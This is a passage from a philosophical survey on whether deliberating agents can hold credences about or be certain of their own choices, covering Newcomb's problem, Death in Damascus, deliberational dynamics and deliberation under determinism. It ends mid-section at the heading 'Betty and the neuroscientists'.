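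Critics of the strong thesis, who according to Liu and Price include Arif Ahmed, Joyce and Rabinowicz, may think this requires too much. Ramsey allowed that a person can later treat her own act as evidence about the past. Someone who decides at noon to smoke can therefore conclude at one o'clock that she is 80% likely to have the gene and that her risk of cancer is 0.42. She can work this out before noon, although her agent probability of cancer if she smokes is only 0.30.

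Price could say that 0.30 is the right figure for choosing and 0.42 the right figure for knowing what to expect afterwards. But the agent has both figures at noon and needs a reason to use only the first in deciding. Causal decision theorists can answer that smoking doesn't cause the gene. Price can't give that reason without circularity, because his theory explains beliefs about causes in terms of agent probabilities.

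## Whether one can be certain of a choice not yet made

Many philosophers would allow the diner a credence of 0.7 that she will order red, but deny that she can be certain what she will order while she is still deciding. This denial is the weak thesis. Rabinowicz notes that some versions rule out certainty, while others rule out belief or knowledge, and he counts Carl Ginet, David Pears and Frederic Schick among the defenders. The difference matters if the diner trusts a fortune-teller who says she will have the red. She believes that she will but doesn't know it, so she could still be deciding under a version that rules out only knowledge.

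The maxim that nobody can decide what she already knows she will do could mean that deciding would be pointless because the matter is settled, that it would be impossible, or that the knowledge is itself a decision, which leaves nothing more to decide. Schick (2012), in *Self-knowledge, uncertainty, and choice*, first published in 1979, distinguishes when people can choose at all from when they see any point in choosing. People can do pointless things, so showing that a decision would be pointless doesn't show that it would be impossible.

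### Knowing by deciding and knowing by inference

In 1958 the philosophers Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued, according to Ogleznev's summary, that deciding to do something is necessarily connected to a kind of certainty about one's own actions that doesn't rely on evidence. A diner who has decided on red wine is sure she will order it, without inferring this from her past orders. If she did infer it from them, Hampshire and Hart thought, she would be treating the order as to some degree involuntary.

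Richard Taylor made a similar argument in 1964, which Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, quotes and criticizes. In premises, it runs:

1. A person can know what she is going to do only by inferring it or by deciding it.
2. If she has inferred it, she has relied on facts that she takes to hold whatever she decides, so she doesn't regard the matter as open.
3. If she has decided it, she has nothing left to deliberate about.
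4. So she can't deliberate about what she knows she is going to do.

Hunt rejects the first premise. People have acquired beliefs about their own future acts by reading tea leaves and visiting fortune-tellers, and they could acquire them through hypnosis or a blow on the head. Taylor could answer that such beliefs aren't knowledge, but Hunt points out that the belief itself supposedly interferes with deciding, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

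The second premise is also doubtful. The diner's friend may expect her to find out that the kitchen is serving beef and to conclude that red wine goes better with it, and so infer that she will order red. His inference depends on her making a decision. If she draws the same inference about herself, she isn't relying only on facts that hold whatever she decides.

Ginet made a stronger claim in 1962, that it is conceptually impossible for a person to know what she will decide before she decides it. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, connects this with Ginet's view that deciding takes a person from uncertainty to a kind of knowledge. The argument is then:

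1. To decide to do something is to pass from uncertainty about whether one will do it to knowledge that one will.
2. Nobody can pass from uncertainty to knowledge about something she already knows.
3. So nobody can decide to do what she already knows she will do.

Hunt, drawing on Alvin Goldman, replies that deciding produces an intention, which differs from a belief. The diner believes "I will order red", while the content of her intention is more like "would that I might order red". Even if both had the same content, intending would be a different attitude from believing, so she could have the belief first and acquire the intention later. Velleman can't give this reply, because he thinks an intention is a belief.

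### People who seem to know what they will decide

Critics have also looked for counterexamples. In one, by the philosopher Philip Quinn, Smith knows that if White invites him tomorrow morning to a concert, he will decide to go. He then learns that White is going to invite him, and infers that he will decide to go. Kapitan answers that Smith probably made up his mind when he learned of the invitation, and that tomorrow he will only rehearse his decision. Someone who decides at night to swim at nine does the same when he wakes and thinks of it again with the same intention.

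Michael Stocker's example is harder to explain this way. A man who hates winter sports is engaged to a woman who loves skiing. He knows that his tastes will come to resemble hers, so he knows he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan asks whether the man really knows this, and whether he is so eager to please her that he already intends to go. But someone can expect to want something later without having decided on it now, and a critic could stipulate that the man still finds the idea of skiing unpleasant and has made no plans.

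Kapitan himself was unsure whether Ginet's claim holds for every decision. Neither example refutes the weak thesis if it is applied only to present choices, since Smith and the engaged man are both predicting decisions they will make later. A counterexample to this narrower thesis must involve someone who is certain of the choice she is making now.

### Openness and fatalism

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, bases a version of the weak thesis on what people take for granted when they deliberate. He describes a hiker who stops at a fork. A companion asks whether he can take either branch, and the hiker says yes, depending on which he chooses. The companion then asks whether anything will cause him to choose one of them, and he says that as far as he can tell, the choice is entirely up to him.

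Kapitan concludes that a person regards an act as open if and only if she makes two assumptions. The first is that she would do it if and only if she chose to. The second is that nothing she believes settles whether she will do it. His example of Nadia shows why he adds the second. Nadia believes she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she also believes that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't regard eating it as open.

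If the hiker believes that he will go left, then by Kapitan's account he can't regard going right as open, because one of his own beliefs settles which way he will go. This applies only to beliefs he has in mind. Kapitan imagines a Mr Hawkins, who decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him. At 2.44 p.m. he has forgotten, and he begins to deliberate whether to play golf instead. He still believes that he will go bowling, in the sense that he will readily agree when the secretary reminds him a minute later, but this belief doesn't stop him from deliberating.

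Hunt asks why a person's belief that she will do something should count among the beliefs that close the matter. A belief in causes that leave her no alternative would close it. But "I will order red" doesn't imply "I can't do otherwise", and Hunt thinks that anyone who infers one from the other is reasoning like a fatalist. The simplest fatalist argument starts from the tautology that if the diner is going to order red, she is going to order red. Writing P for "she will order red" and □ for "necessarily", the argument is

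P, □(P → P), therefore □P.

This argument is invalid because only the conditional is necessary. A more sophisticated fatalist says that it was true before the diner was born that she would order red, and that she can't change the past. Hunt answers with a distinction from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Such a truth is about the past only in its wording, because it depends on what she orders tonight.

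Hunt suspects that the weak thesis seems obvious because fatalism is tempting. He imagines a soldier in a foxhole who reasons that he will either be hit by a bullet or not, so keeping his head down is either useless or unnecessary. The soldier forgets that whether he is hit may depend on where his head is. A diner would make a similar mistake if she thought it pointless to decide on red because she was certain to order it, since she will order it only if she decides to.

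Theologians face the same question about God. Richard La Croix argued in 1976 that a being who always knows the whole future can't decide anything, because it would first have to not know what it would decide. Quinn replied that God might have made every decision at the first moment of time. Kapitan defends La Croix by arguing that God would still have to regard an act as open in order to decide on it, and so would have to believe that he hadn't yet decided. Since God's beliefs are all true, he wouldn't have decided, which contradicts the supposition that he had. Hunt answers that an omniscient being would infer "this is unavoidable" from "this will happen" only if a sound argument supported the inference. He thinks the only serious candidate is the argument that God's past beliefs are infallible and that nobody can now change them.

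### Forecasts shown to the chooser

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay asks what happens when a person reads a forecast of her own choice. His example is a woman choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who knows the complete state of her brain works out that she will choose porridge and hands her the forecast. Reading it changes her brain, so the forecast is now based on a state her brain is no longer in. If the observer tries to allow for the effect of reading the forecast, he must also allow for the effect of reading the amended one, and so on without end. MacKay concludes that for the person who reads it, the forecast is "merely an invitation to choose how to act".

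He used this to distinguish voluntary acts from involuntary ones. Once a sneeze has gone far enough, an observer can tell the person that she is about to sneeze, and she can't stop it. He thought that nobody could tell her what she would voluntarily do without risking that she would do something else, even if her brain were fully deterministic.

MacKay credited the basic logical point to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that a predicting machine can't completely predict itself. One of Popper's reasons was that the machine would also have to describe its own describing, which is part of what it has to predict.

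MacKay's regress doesn't always prevent a correct announcement, because a forecast that affects behaviour can have a fixed point, where the prediction stays true after the agent reads it. Someone who loves porridge and doesn't mind being predicted will still eat it after reading a forecast that she will, so an observer who knows this can show her the forecast without making it false. MacKay's argument works for people who would react to any forecast by making it false. It would work equally well for a machine that prints 1 whenever it reads 0, and 0 whenever it reads 1, so the ability to make a forecast false isn't enough for free choice.

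The argument also doesn't apply to forecasts kept secret from the agent, as MacKay accepts. Popper's limit on self-prediction is more relevant to the diner, who can't keep a forecast from herself, but it applies only to complete predictions. She can be sure that she will order red without predicting everything that will happen in her brain before then.

Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* draws a conclusion that fits these arguments better, which is that if people are free to choose, it won't always be possible to predict what they will do, even with full information and even if nothing about their choices is random. This is weaker than Levi's slogan because it allows that people can sometimes predict a choice they are still deliberating about, but broader because it also covers predictions by other people.

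Askell traces the case of the defiant Bob and the prediction machine to three assumptions that can't all be true: that one process can accurately predict any process, that another always does the opposite of any prediction it reads about itself, and that the second can use the first. The halting problem has the same structure. If one program could determine whether any program will eventually stop, someone could use it to write a second program that does the opposite of whatever the first predicts about it. Askell adds that Bob might be unable to defy his own predictions if he can't avoid forming an accurate one between deciding on an act and performing it. These arguments don't rule out certainty for a diner who doesn't want to defy a prediction.

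### Two standpoints

Some philosophers say that a person can be certain of her choice, but not from the standpoint from which she makes it. The idea comes from Kant, who wrote that a rational being's will "cannot be a will of its own except under the idea of freedom" (quoted in Kapitan). Someone reasoning about what to do must regard her conclusion as the work of her own reason, not of outside influences. From a theoretical standpoint, the diner's order is an event with causes, and she might predict it as she would anyone else's. From a practical standpoint, it is something for her to decide by considering reasons. Soteriou, in *Determining the Future*, connects the practical standpoint with people's sense, from their position in time, that the future is open.

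Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* argues that the metaphor of standpoints causes more confusion than it removes. The metaphor has led philosophers to claim that people may, or must, ignore predictions about themselves when they decide, and that nobody can both treat an outcome as certain and decide about it from the same standpoint. But people routinely use predictions about themselves to make good decisions. A tennis player who expects to lose may decide to throw the match to save her strength, and someone who knows she forgets passwords may decide to write one down.

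Rabinowicz describes a psychological version of the standpoints, in which one part of the mind estimates probabilities and another makes choices. The choosing part needs many of these estimates, such as how likely each act is to succeed, so the separation could only be partial. A defender would have to say that forecasts of the person's present choice don't reach the choosing part.

### Certain, but still up to her

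Hieronymi thinks defenders of the weak thesis confuse certainty with imperviousness. An outcome is impervious if a person's decisions can't affect it, which usually makes it unreasonable to decide whether to bring it about. Everyone's eventual death is both certain and impervious. But suppose someone has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing she does can change that chance. The outcome is uncertain but impervious, so she has nothing to decide about it and can only plan around it.

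If it is unreasonable to make a decision that can't affect the outcome, even when the outcome is uncertain, then certainty may not be what makes deciding unreasonable in other cases. Hieronymi describes people who are certain that they will take a job or marry their partner, but who don't think the outcome is beyond their control. They are certain partly because they are certain how they will decide, and it would be unreasonable for them to skip the decision and wait for the wedding to happen.

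She grants that a decision involves alternatives, since it answers a yes-or-no question. But she denies that the person deciding has to seriously imagine a future in which they give the other answer. Someone who asks whether twice two is four also faces a yes-or-no question, but doesn't need to entertain the idea that it isn't four.

The best reply is that such people are certain they will marry because they have already decided to, so their certainty results from the decision rather than predicting it. Hieronymi accepts part of this, granting that someone who predicts her choice by going over the same reasons that will lead her to make it may find that she has made it. A convincing counterexample therefore needs certainty that comes from something other than the decision or the reasons for it.

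In Hieronymi's main example, a woman is thinking about adopting a child. Her best friend is confident that she will do it, and she trusts her friend's judgment. "Yes, I know I will," she admits. But the decision is complicated, and she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects she will. Hieronymi thinks that as the woman comes to see them, her confidence in the forecast will naturally grow. It would be strange if she had to give up the forecast to reach the decision it predicts.

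In a more fanciful example, a woman who struggles to keep up a morning walk pays neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to ensure that she decides to go every day at 7.30. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, but she is still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7.30 she thinks "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk". Her prediction alone wouldn't have got her off the couch, because the scientists had to make her decide to walk for her to do it intentionally.

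Her certainty that she will walk rests on her beliefs about the scientists, not on a decision of her own. An opponent can say that when she paid the fee, she decided to walk every morning. But by the time she is on the couch she has changed her mind, and she is still certain that she will go. If she learned at 7.25 that the chip's battery was flat, she would stop expecting to walk, whereas someone who still intended to walk could go on expecting it.

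This doesn't refute the narrower version of the weak thesis, because until 7.30 she is predicting a later choice. The opponent can say that she loses her certainty, or loses sight of it, for the moment when she changes her mind. Hieronymi finds this reply neither natural nor necessary, but the moment is so short that it is hard to tell. Some will also doubt that a thought produced by a chip is the woman's own decision.

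The adoption example avoids both problems, since the woman is deliberating now, perhaps for weeks, and nobody is controlling her. An opponent could say that she has already decided without noticing. Her friend could test this by admitting that she made the forecast only to be encouraging. If the woman's confidence fell while her opinion of adopting stayed the same, her confidence had come from the forecast and not from a decision.

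### What would settle the dispute

Kapitan thought the question called for "deeper psychological investigation", and part of it does seem to be psychological. Useful evidence would come from people who are confident about a present choice because someone else has predicted it. If their confidence depended on how reliable the predictor was, and they kept weighing reasons that could still change their minds, it would be hard to say that they had already decided. Investigators would also need to show that these people were certain, not just very confident, since the weak thesis is compatible with a credence of 0.99. One sign of certainty would be that they relied on the outcome when making other plans, as they do with other things they take for granted.

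Evidence of this kind wouldn't settle what counts as deliberating. On Kapitan's account, the woman who is sure she will adopt no longer regards the matter as open, so she isn't deliberating. On Hieronymi's, she can still deliberate, because it is enough that the outcome depends on her decision. The case for Hieronymi's account is that the woman still has to find reasons that convince her and form an intention to adopt, much as a student who trusts the answer at the back of the book still has to find the proof.

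A defender could still reserve the word "deliberation" for people who are uncertain what they will do. The weak thesis would then be true by definition, but a definition is not enough for Levi's argument from vacuity, which depends on the claim that a diner who is certain she will order red no longer has white as an option. If she can be certain and still reject the white for a reason, principles of choice still have an option to rule out, so they are not vacuous.

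## Whether theories of rational choice need probabilities for acts

Spohn held that decision-makers have no use for credences about their own choices. Whether he was right depends partly on the theory of rational choice, because the leading theories treat acts differently.

### Three formulas

In the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, an agent is uncertain about states of the world, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Ordering red assigns one outcome to the state in which the kitchen serves beef and another to the state in which it serves fish. The expected utility of an act f is a sum over the states s:

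EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

Only states have probabilities, so the formula does not include a probability for f. The diner's values of 8.4 for red and 5 for white come from this kind of calculation. Levi pointed out that Savage's distinction between acts and states is relative to a decision, so the same proposition can be an act in one decision and a state in another. Ordering red is an act for the diner but a state for a waiter deciding whether to open another bottle.

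Richard Jeffrey rejected the division, because people's acts are part of nature too. He treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and gave all of them probabilities. In his evidential decision theory, the value of an act A is a sum over the states S:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(S and A).

If P(S | A) is the ratio P(S and A) / P(A), the agent needs a credence in A before she can value it.

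Causal decision theory uses a third formula. David Lewis stated it in 1981 in terms of "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. If K stands for these hypotheses,

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A).

Evidential decision theorists can avoid assigning a probability P(A) to an act by taking conditional credences as basic, as Hájek does. Spohn's models also avoid it, because they use a separate set of probabilities for each act. Levi accepted theories of this form and regarded Savage's as the special case in which each state has the same probability whatever the agent does. He objected only to Jeffrey's assigning probabilities to the acts themselves.

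The causal formula does not include P(A), but it can be harder to use if the agent has no credences about her own acts. If she thinks K is more likely given one act than another, lacking those credences leaves her without a credence in K, just as the holidaymaker had no credence that his wife would worry. Hájek concludes that she cannot calculate a causal expected utility without option-credences, though how much this matters varies from case to case.

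### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the evidential and causal theories conflict is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

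Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that her credence that the million is there is 0.9 given that she takes one box, and 0.1 given that she takes both. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility,

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000,

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000.

On the evidential theory she should take one box, but on the causal theory she should take both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If her credence that the million is there is m, taking one box is worth 1,000,000m and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever m is. So she can apply the causal theory without knowing m or having a credence about her own choice.

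Levi argued that the evidential calculation often depends on a credence the agent should not have. Stories about the predictor usually describe how often people do what he predicted. Suppose that 90% of those he expects to take one box do so, and that 90% of those he expects to take both do so. Jeffrey's formula needs the reverse, which is how likely each prediction is given the agent's choice. If w is her credence that he predicted one box, then

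P(he predicted one box | she takes one box) = 0.9w / (0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)).

The denominator is her credence that she will take one box, so she needs an option-credence to do the calculation. The result can also depend on w. If w is 0.5, the conditional credence is 0.9, as in Huttegger's version. If w is 0.0001, taking one box is worth about 899 and taking both is worth about 1,011, so even on the evidential theory she should take both.

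Levi concluded that if deliberation crowds out prediction, such cases are "not proper decision problems" and do not reveal a conflict between the causal theory and its rivals. He added that if causal decision theorists always gave the same advice as Savage, it would be hard to see why the debate mattered.

The conclusion holds only when the story gives the predictor's reliability in this direction. Huttegger's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are already conditional on her choice, so an evidential decision theorist who takes conditional credences as basic can use them directly, without w or an option-credence. An agent without option-credences still can't have a credence about whether the million is there, because that credence would depend on her option-credences.

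Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that causal decision theory does not require agents to predict their own acts. Jeffrey had come to think that people facing correlations as strong as those in Newcomb problems could not see themselves as choosing freely. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce replied that a deliberating agent creates her own evidence about her act, and that in Newcomb problems this evidence outweighs the earlier correlations. On this view she is making a real choice, and Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

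The 2002 reply works for Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either state. It is less convincing when neither act is better in every state.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a decision of that kind in 1978. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he will come for her tomorrow. He will go to the city where he has predicted she will be, either Damascus or Aleppo, and she will survive only if he is wrong. Suppose that his prediction is 90% reliable whichever city she chooses, that survival is worth 1, and that making the trip to Aleppo subtracts 0.1.

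Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. She survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and in Aleppo if he is in Damascus, so

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

U(Aleppo) = 1 − (0.1 + 0.8p) − 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.8p.

If she is sure that she will stay, Aleppo is worth 0.8 and Damascus 0.1. If she is sure that she will go, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 0.9. If p is her probability that she will go, the two are equal when 1.6p = 0.7, so p = 0.4375 and each is worth 0.45. Decision theorists call this "decision dependence", and Fusco (2023) uses it in a defence of the causal theory.

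The evidential theory gives an answer without using p. Given that she goes to Aleppo, she has a 0.1 chance of surviving, and the trip subtracts 0.1, so going is worth 0. Staying is worth 0.1, so she should stay.

A causal decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis could give the traveller a single credence q that Death will be in Aleppo, the same whichever city she considers. Spohn's ordinary models treat in this way everything that an act doesn't influence. She should then go to Aleppo if q is below 0.45. But she can't base q on her expectations about her own choice or on Death's 90% reliability in predicting it. If q were 0.3, she would go to Aleppo even though she knows that travellers who go there usually find Death waiting.

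### Deliberation as a change in credences

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which an agent repeatedly revises her credences about which option she will choose. Suppose the traveller follows the rule that Joyce took from him and starts with p = 0.2. Aleppo is then worth 0.64 and Damascus 0.26, so she becomes more confident that she will go there rather than to Damascus. Her credence rises to 0.381, then 0.430, then 0.436. If she starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.468 and then 0.441, approaching 0.4375 as it does from 0.2.

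She might instead act on her first calculation and leave for Aleppo. Joyce thinks this misapplies the causal theory, which determines how she should value each act at a given moment but not whether she should act on those values yet. He thinks she should first take account of all her available evidence about what her acts would cause, and she should also be able to believe, given those values, that she will do what is best. At p = 0.2 she meets neither condition. Aleppo looks better only because she thinks she probably won't go, and once she notices that it looks better, she has evidence that she will.

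Where she settles depends on what she holds fixed, as it does for the would-be assassin. She settles at p = 0.4375 if she assumes that each choice remains equally strong evidence about the prediction. If she instead holds fixed that 90% of people do what Death predicted, she settles where her credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.45, which makes p equal to 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.46. Joyce associates the first method with the view that prior causes do not constrain free choices, and the second with the view that a free choice can be partly an effect of prior causes.

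At either figure, the traveller has finished revising her credences but has not chosen a city. In Joyce's view, she may pick either, like the diner with two equally good wines, even though on the first method she leans towards Damascus, with a credence of 0.5625. She ends up believing that people with her motives stay 56.25% of the time, but she need not believe this is the probability that she will stay.

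Whichever city she picks, she will wish she had picked the other once she is sure of her choice. In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2007) holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. Arntzenius's solution, as Hájek describes it, is to count her final credences as a "mixed decision" to perform each act with a certain probability. At p = 0.4375 neither city looks better to her, so she has no reason to regret being in that state of mind. But she must still spend tomorrow in one city or the other. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

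Joyce accepts the regret, because neither act would still look best once the agent had irrevocably chosen it. Tossing a coin doesn't necessarily help. If her plan to toss it is no evidence of where Death is, the value of tossing is an average of the values of going to each city, so it can't be higher than both.

The traveller's option-credences are therefore useful because they show her why she shouldn't act on her first calculation, but they lead her only to a tie between her options.

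### Whether deliberation reconciles the two theories

Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells hoped that deliberation would lead evidential decision theorists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can foresee a person's choice, something about her presumably causes both his prediction and her choice. Eells argued that in a rational person this common cause could affect the choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The million is then equally likely whatever she does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

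Skyrms found that deliberation can stop before the person is certain what she will do. He assumed that the correlation between choice and prediction fades as she approaches certainty. Let x be her credence that she will take both boxes. To illustrate with numbers, suppose that her credence in the million is 3.2x(1 − x) higher given that she takes one box than given that she takes both. This gap is 0.8 when x is 0.5, and 0 when she is certain either way. Taking one box is better as long as the gap is more than 0.001, because a 0.001 chance of a million dollars is worth $1,000, which is what she gains by taking the second box. If she starts at 0.5, she grows more confident that she will take one box until x is about 0.0003. At that point the two acts are equally good, so she stops, almost certain that she will take one box.

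Huttegger objects that she has no reason to stop there. As long as her choice is evidence about the prediction, she has more to learn about her own beliefs and desires. In his model the gap keeps closing even when the two acts are equally good. If it starts at 0.8 and halves at each step, it falls below 0.001 after ten steps. From then on taking both boxes is better, and her credence that she will do so stops falling and rises towards 1.

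The result depends on the gap continuing to close, and Huttegger doesn't think it always will. He expects it to close for someone who acts with "integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If she thinks the predictor knows of hidden influences on her choice, the gap may stay large, and on the evidential theory she should still take one box. Lewis had objected to Eells that a theory of choice should also cover people who lack such self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that we should compare two theories in their best versions.

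Huttegger assumes that people may have credences about their own acts, so his model is not evidence that they may. If a present choice is irrelevant to the past, as Ramsey claimed, evidential and causal decision theory agree in Newcomb's problem immediately, without any such credences. Huttegger considers his own reconciliation of the two theories more modest because it allows that some choices are evidence about the past even for the person making them.

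### Spohn's later view

Spohn had long argued for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but by 2012 he had changed his mind while remaining a causal decision theorist. He compares the problem with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, which would make her ill for a few hours. If a brain scanner detects the intention, she will get the money even if she doesn't drink. By noon the scan will be over, so drinking will bring her nothing but illness. She can foresee this, so it seems that she can't form the intention.

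Spohn answers by distinguishing the decision from the act. Suppose her decision to drink, made before midnight, includes a commitment not to reconsider. It then causes both the successful scan and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings her $10,000 and a few hours of illness, and deciding not to drink brings neither, so she should decide to drink.

He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If a person's decision to take one box comes early enough to influence the predictor, it causes both the prediction and the act, and she gets the million without any cause working backwards in time. A model that leaves out the decision shows only a connection between her act and the earlier prediction.

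An agent in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until after the predictor has acted, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, by being rational, and that she discovers this by deliberating. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people can hold for years without thinking about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. An unnoticed belief is easier to accept than an unnoticed decision, since someone inclined towards one box might still think it over and take both.

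In a blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises an objection to evidential decision theory that he extends to Spohn's later view. He imagines someone who wants only the best outcome and knows that, whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes would lead to a better outcome than taking one. She knows she ought to take both, yet the theory makes doing so irrational. Spohn can reply that her decision helped to determine what the predictor did, so she can't treat the prediction as settled independently of it, but this reply works only if she decided early enough to influence the prediction.

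The new theory also changed Spohn's position on probabilities for acts. His reflexive models, in which the agent explains what she does, assign probabilities to both decisions and acts, and she is certain which decision situation she is in. He kept his old principle only for the ordinary model in which she compares her options and chooses, which still contains no probabilities for the acts she is deciding on. A theorist obtains this model from the reflexive one by removing the agent's present decision and cutting the causal links leading into those acts.

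### What an option is

Both the evidential and the causal formulas start from a given list of acts to evaluate. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that ordinary descriptions of acts don't provide one. Suppose someone finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. If "I eat a blueberry" were one of her options, its expected utility would leave out the risk of poisoning. Similarly, "I raise my arm" entails that she isn't paralysed, but that gives her no reason to raise it. Schwarz thinks an option should be something she can become certain of just by choosing it, and neither description meets that condition.

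Describing options as decisions doesn't solve the problem, because a person can be unsure exactly what she has decided. Jeffrey's example of a marksman shows another difficulty. The marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he has no separate description in mind for each. Jeffrey suggests that an agent chooses a set of probabilities for various acts, but Schwarz objects that this doesn't explain where the probabilities come from.

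He proposes adding special propositions to the agent's probability function, one for each internal state that can control her behaviour. In a robot, these states might be motor commands. Let L* be the proposition for the command that normally moves the robot left. L* doesn't describe the command or its effects, and the robot learns from experience what tends to follow when it chooses L*. If the floor may be slippery or a glass wall may be in the way, the robot's probability that it will move left given L* might be 0.8. When it chooses L*, it becomes certain of L* but not that it will move left.

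This separates what an agent controls from what she can only expect to happen, but the question of option-credences remains. Suppose the robot's only other command never moves it left. Its probability of moving left is then 0.8 × P(L*), so a credence of 0.56 in moving left implies that P(L*) is 0.7. Schwarz suggests that theorists might reserve the word "credence" for ordinary propositions, since L* doesn't describe a way the world might be. The strong thesis would then hold for L* as a matter of terminology. But the 0.56 would still be an ordinary credence, and anyone who wants to leave L* without a probability has to give up that credence too.

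## Whether someone who believes in determinism can deliberate

To treat an act as an option, a person has to think it is under her control, and believing in determinism seems to conflict with this. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens at every other time. If the diner accepts it, she believes that the past and the laws already settle which wine she will order. Only one wine is then possible for her, yet choosing between red and white seems to require believing that both are open. The puzzle arises even though a determinist usually has no idea which choice the past has settled.

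### The locked door

Richard Taylor argued in the 1960s that a person deliberating about an act must regard it as up to her, and that she can't do so if she thinks conditions beyond her control will determine her choice. Peter van Inwagen developed the argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He held that anyone deliberating about whether to do A or B shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do either. A determinist who thinks she can do only one of them therefore contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. Van Inwagen wrote, in a passage quoted by Kapitan, that rejecting free will leads to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

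Van Inwagen imagined a person in a room with two doors. She believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she doesn't know which is which. She can wonder which handle to try first, but it seems that she can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Taylor gave a similar example of a soldier who knows that he must obey today's order about carrying arms but hasn't yet read it. Both thought that such people can't deliberate because they don't believe that both acts are possible for them. A determinist seems to be in the same position, since she believes that every option but one is closed and doesn't know which one is open.

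In *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, Caruso (2020) answers that he rationally deliberated one morning about what to wear while believing in determinism, and that he is surer of this than of any argument against it. His opponents can accept that he deliberated but deny that he did so rationally. Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, holds that rational deliberation requires having no inconsistent beliefs that bear on it. On this view, someone who believes he can't fly to Mars can't rationally deliberate about flying there, because deliberating commits him to thinking he might be able to.

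Kapitan argues that a determinist can deliberate without holding conflicting beliefs. When she chooses between red and white wine, she believes that something has already determined which she will order, but she need not believe that it has determined she will order the red, or that it has determined she will order the white. Her beliefs would conflict if she also assumed that nothing had determined her choice, but Kapitan thinks a deliberator assumes only that none of her beliefs settles it. He suspects that his opponents confuse not believing that something determines an act with believing that nothing does.

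### What a determinist can consistently believe

Kapitan's distinction doesn't explain what is wrong in the room with two doors, because leaving by either door is consistent with what the person there believes. Philosophers who think determinists can deliberate rationally therefore add that a deliberator must believe her deliberation will be effective. Kapitan, Randolph Clarke, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom each formulated a version of this condition, though Clarke did not endorse his.

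| Version | What a deliberator must believe | Why the person in the room doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Kapitan | She would perform each act if and only if she chose to | If she chose the locked door, she wouldn't get through it |
| Clarke | If she chose either act, she could perform it on the basis of her deliberation | Her deliberation can't get her through a locked door |
| Nelkin | Her deliberation will explain why she performs one act rather than the other | The lock explains why she leaves by one door rather than the other |
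| Pereboom | If she judged either act best, she would normally perform it on that basis | Judging the locked door best wouldn't open it |

Pereboom also requires that a deliberator have the uncertainty the weak thesis describes, and that she must not believe any of her options conflicts with something she treats as settled. The person in the room meets both requirements for both doors, so only the condition in the table explains why she can't deliberate. Pereboom includes "normally" because people can deliberate while suspecting that they may act against their own judgement. For example, a millionaire can decide how much to give to charity while thinking she may give less than she should.

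The diner can satisfy all of these conditions. She can believe that she would order the red if she judged it best, and the white if she judged that best, while also believing that the past determines which one she will judge best.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still can't explain why deliberation is irrational in some cases and appropriate in others. One difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. The person in the room imagines choosing the locked door with the lock as it is, so she thinks the choice would fail. But if the diner is going to order red, she can't order white with the past and the laws of nature as they are. A defender of Pereboom needs a reason to hold the lock fixed but not everything that settles the diner's choice. The natural answer is that the lock would stop the person from carrying out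 her choice, whereas the past produces the diner's order through her choice.

### Betty and the neuroscientists

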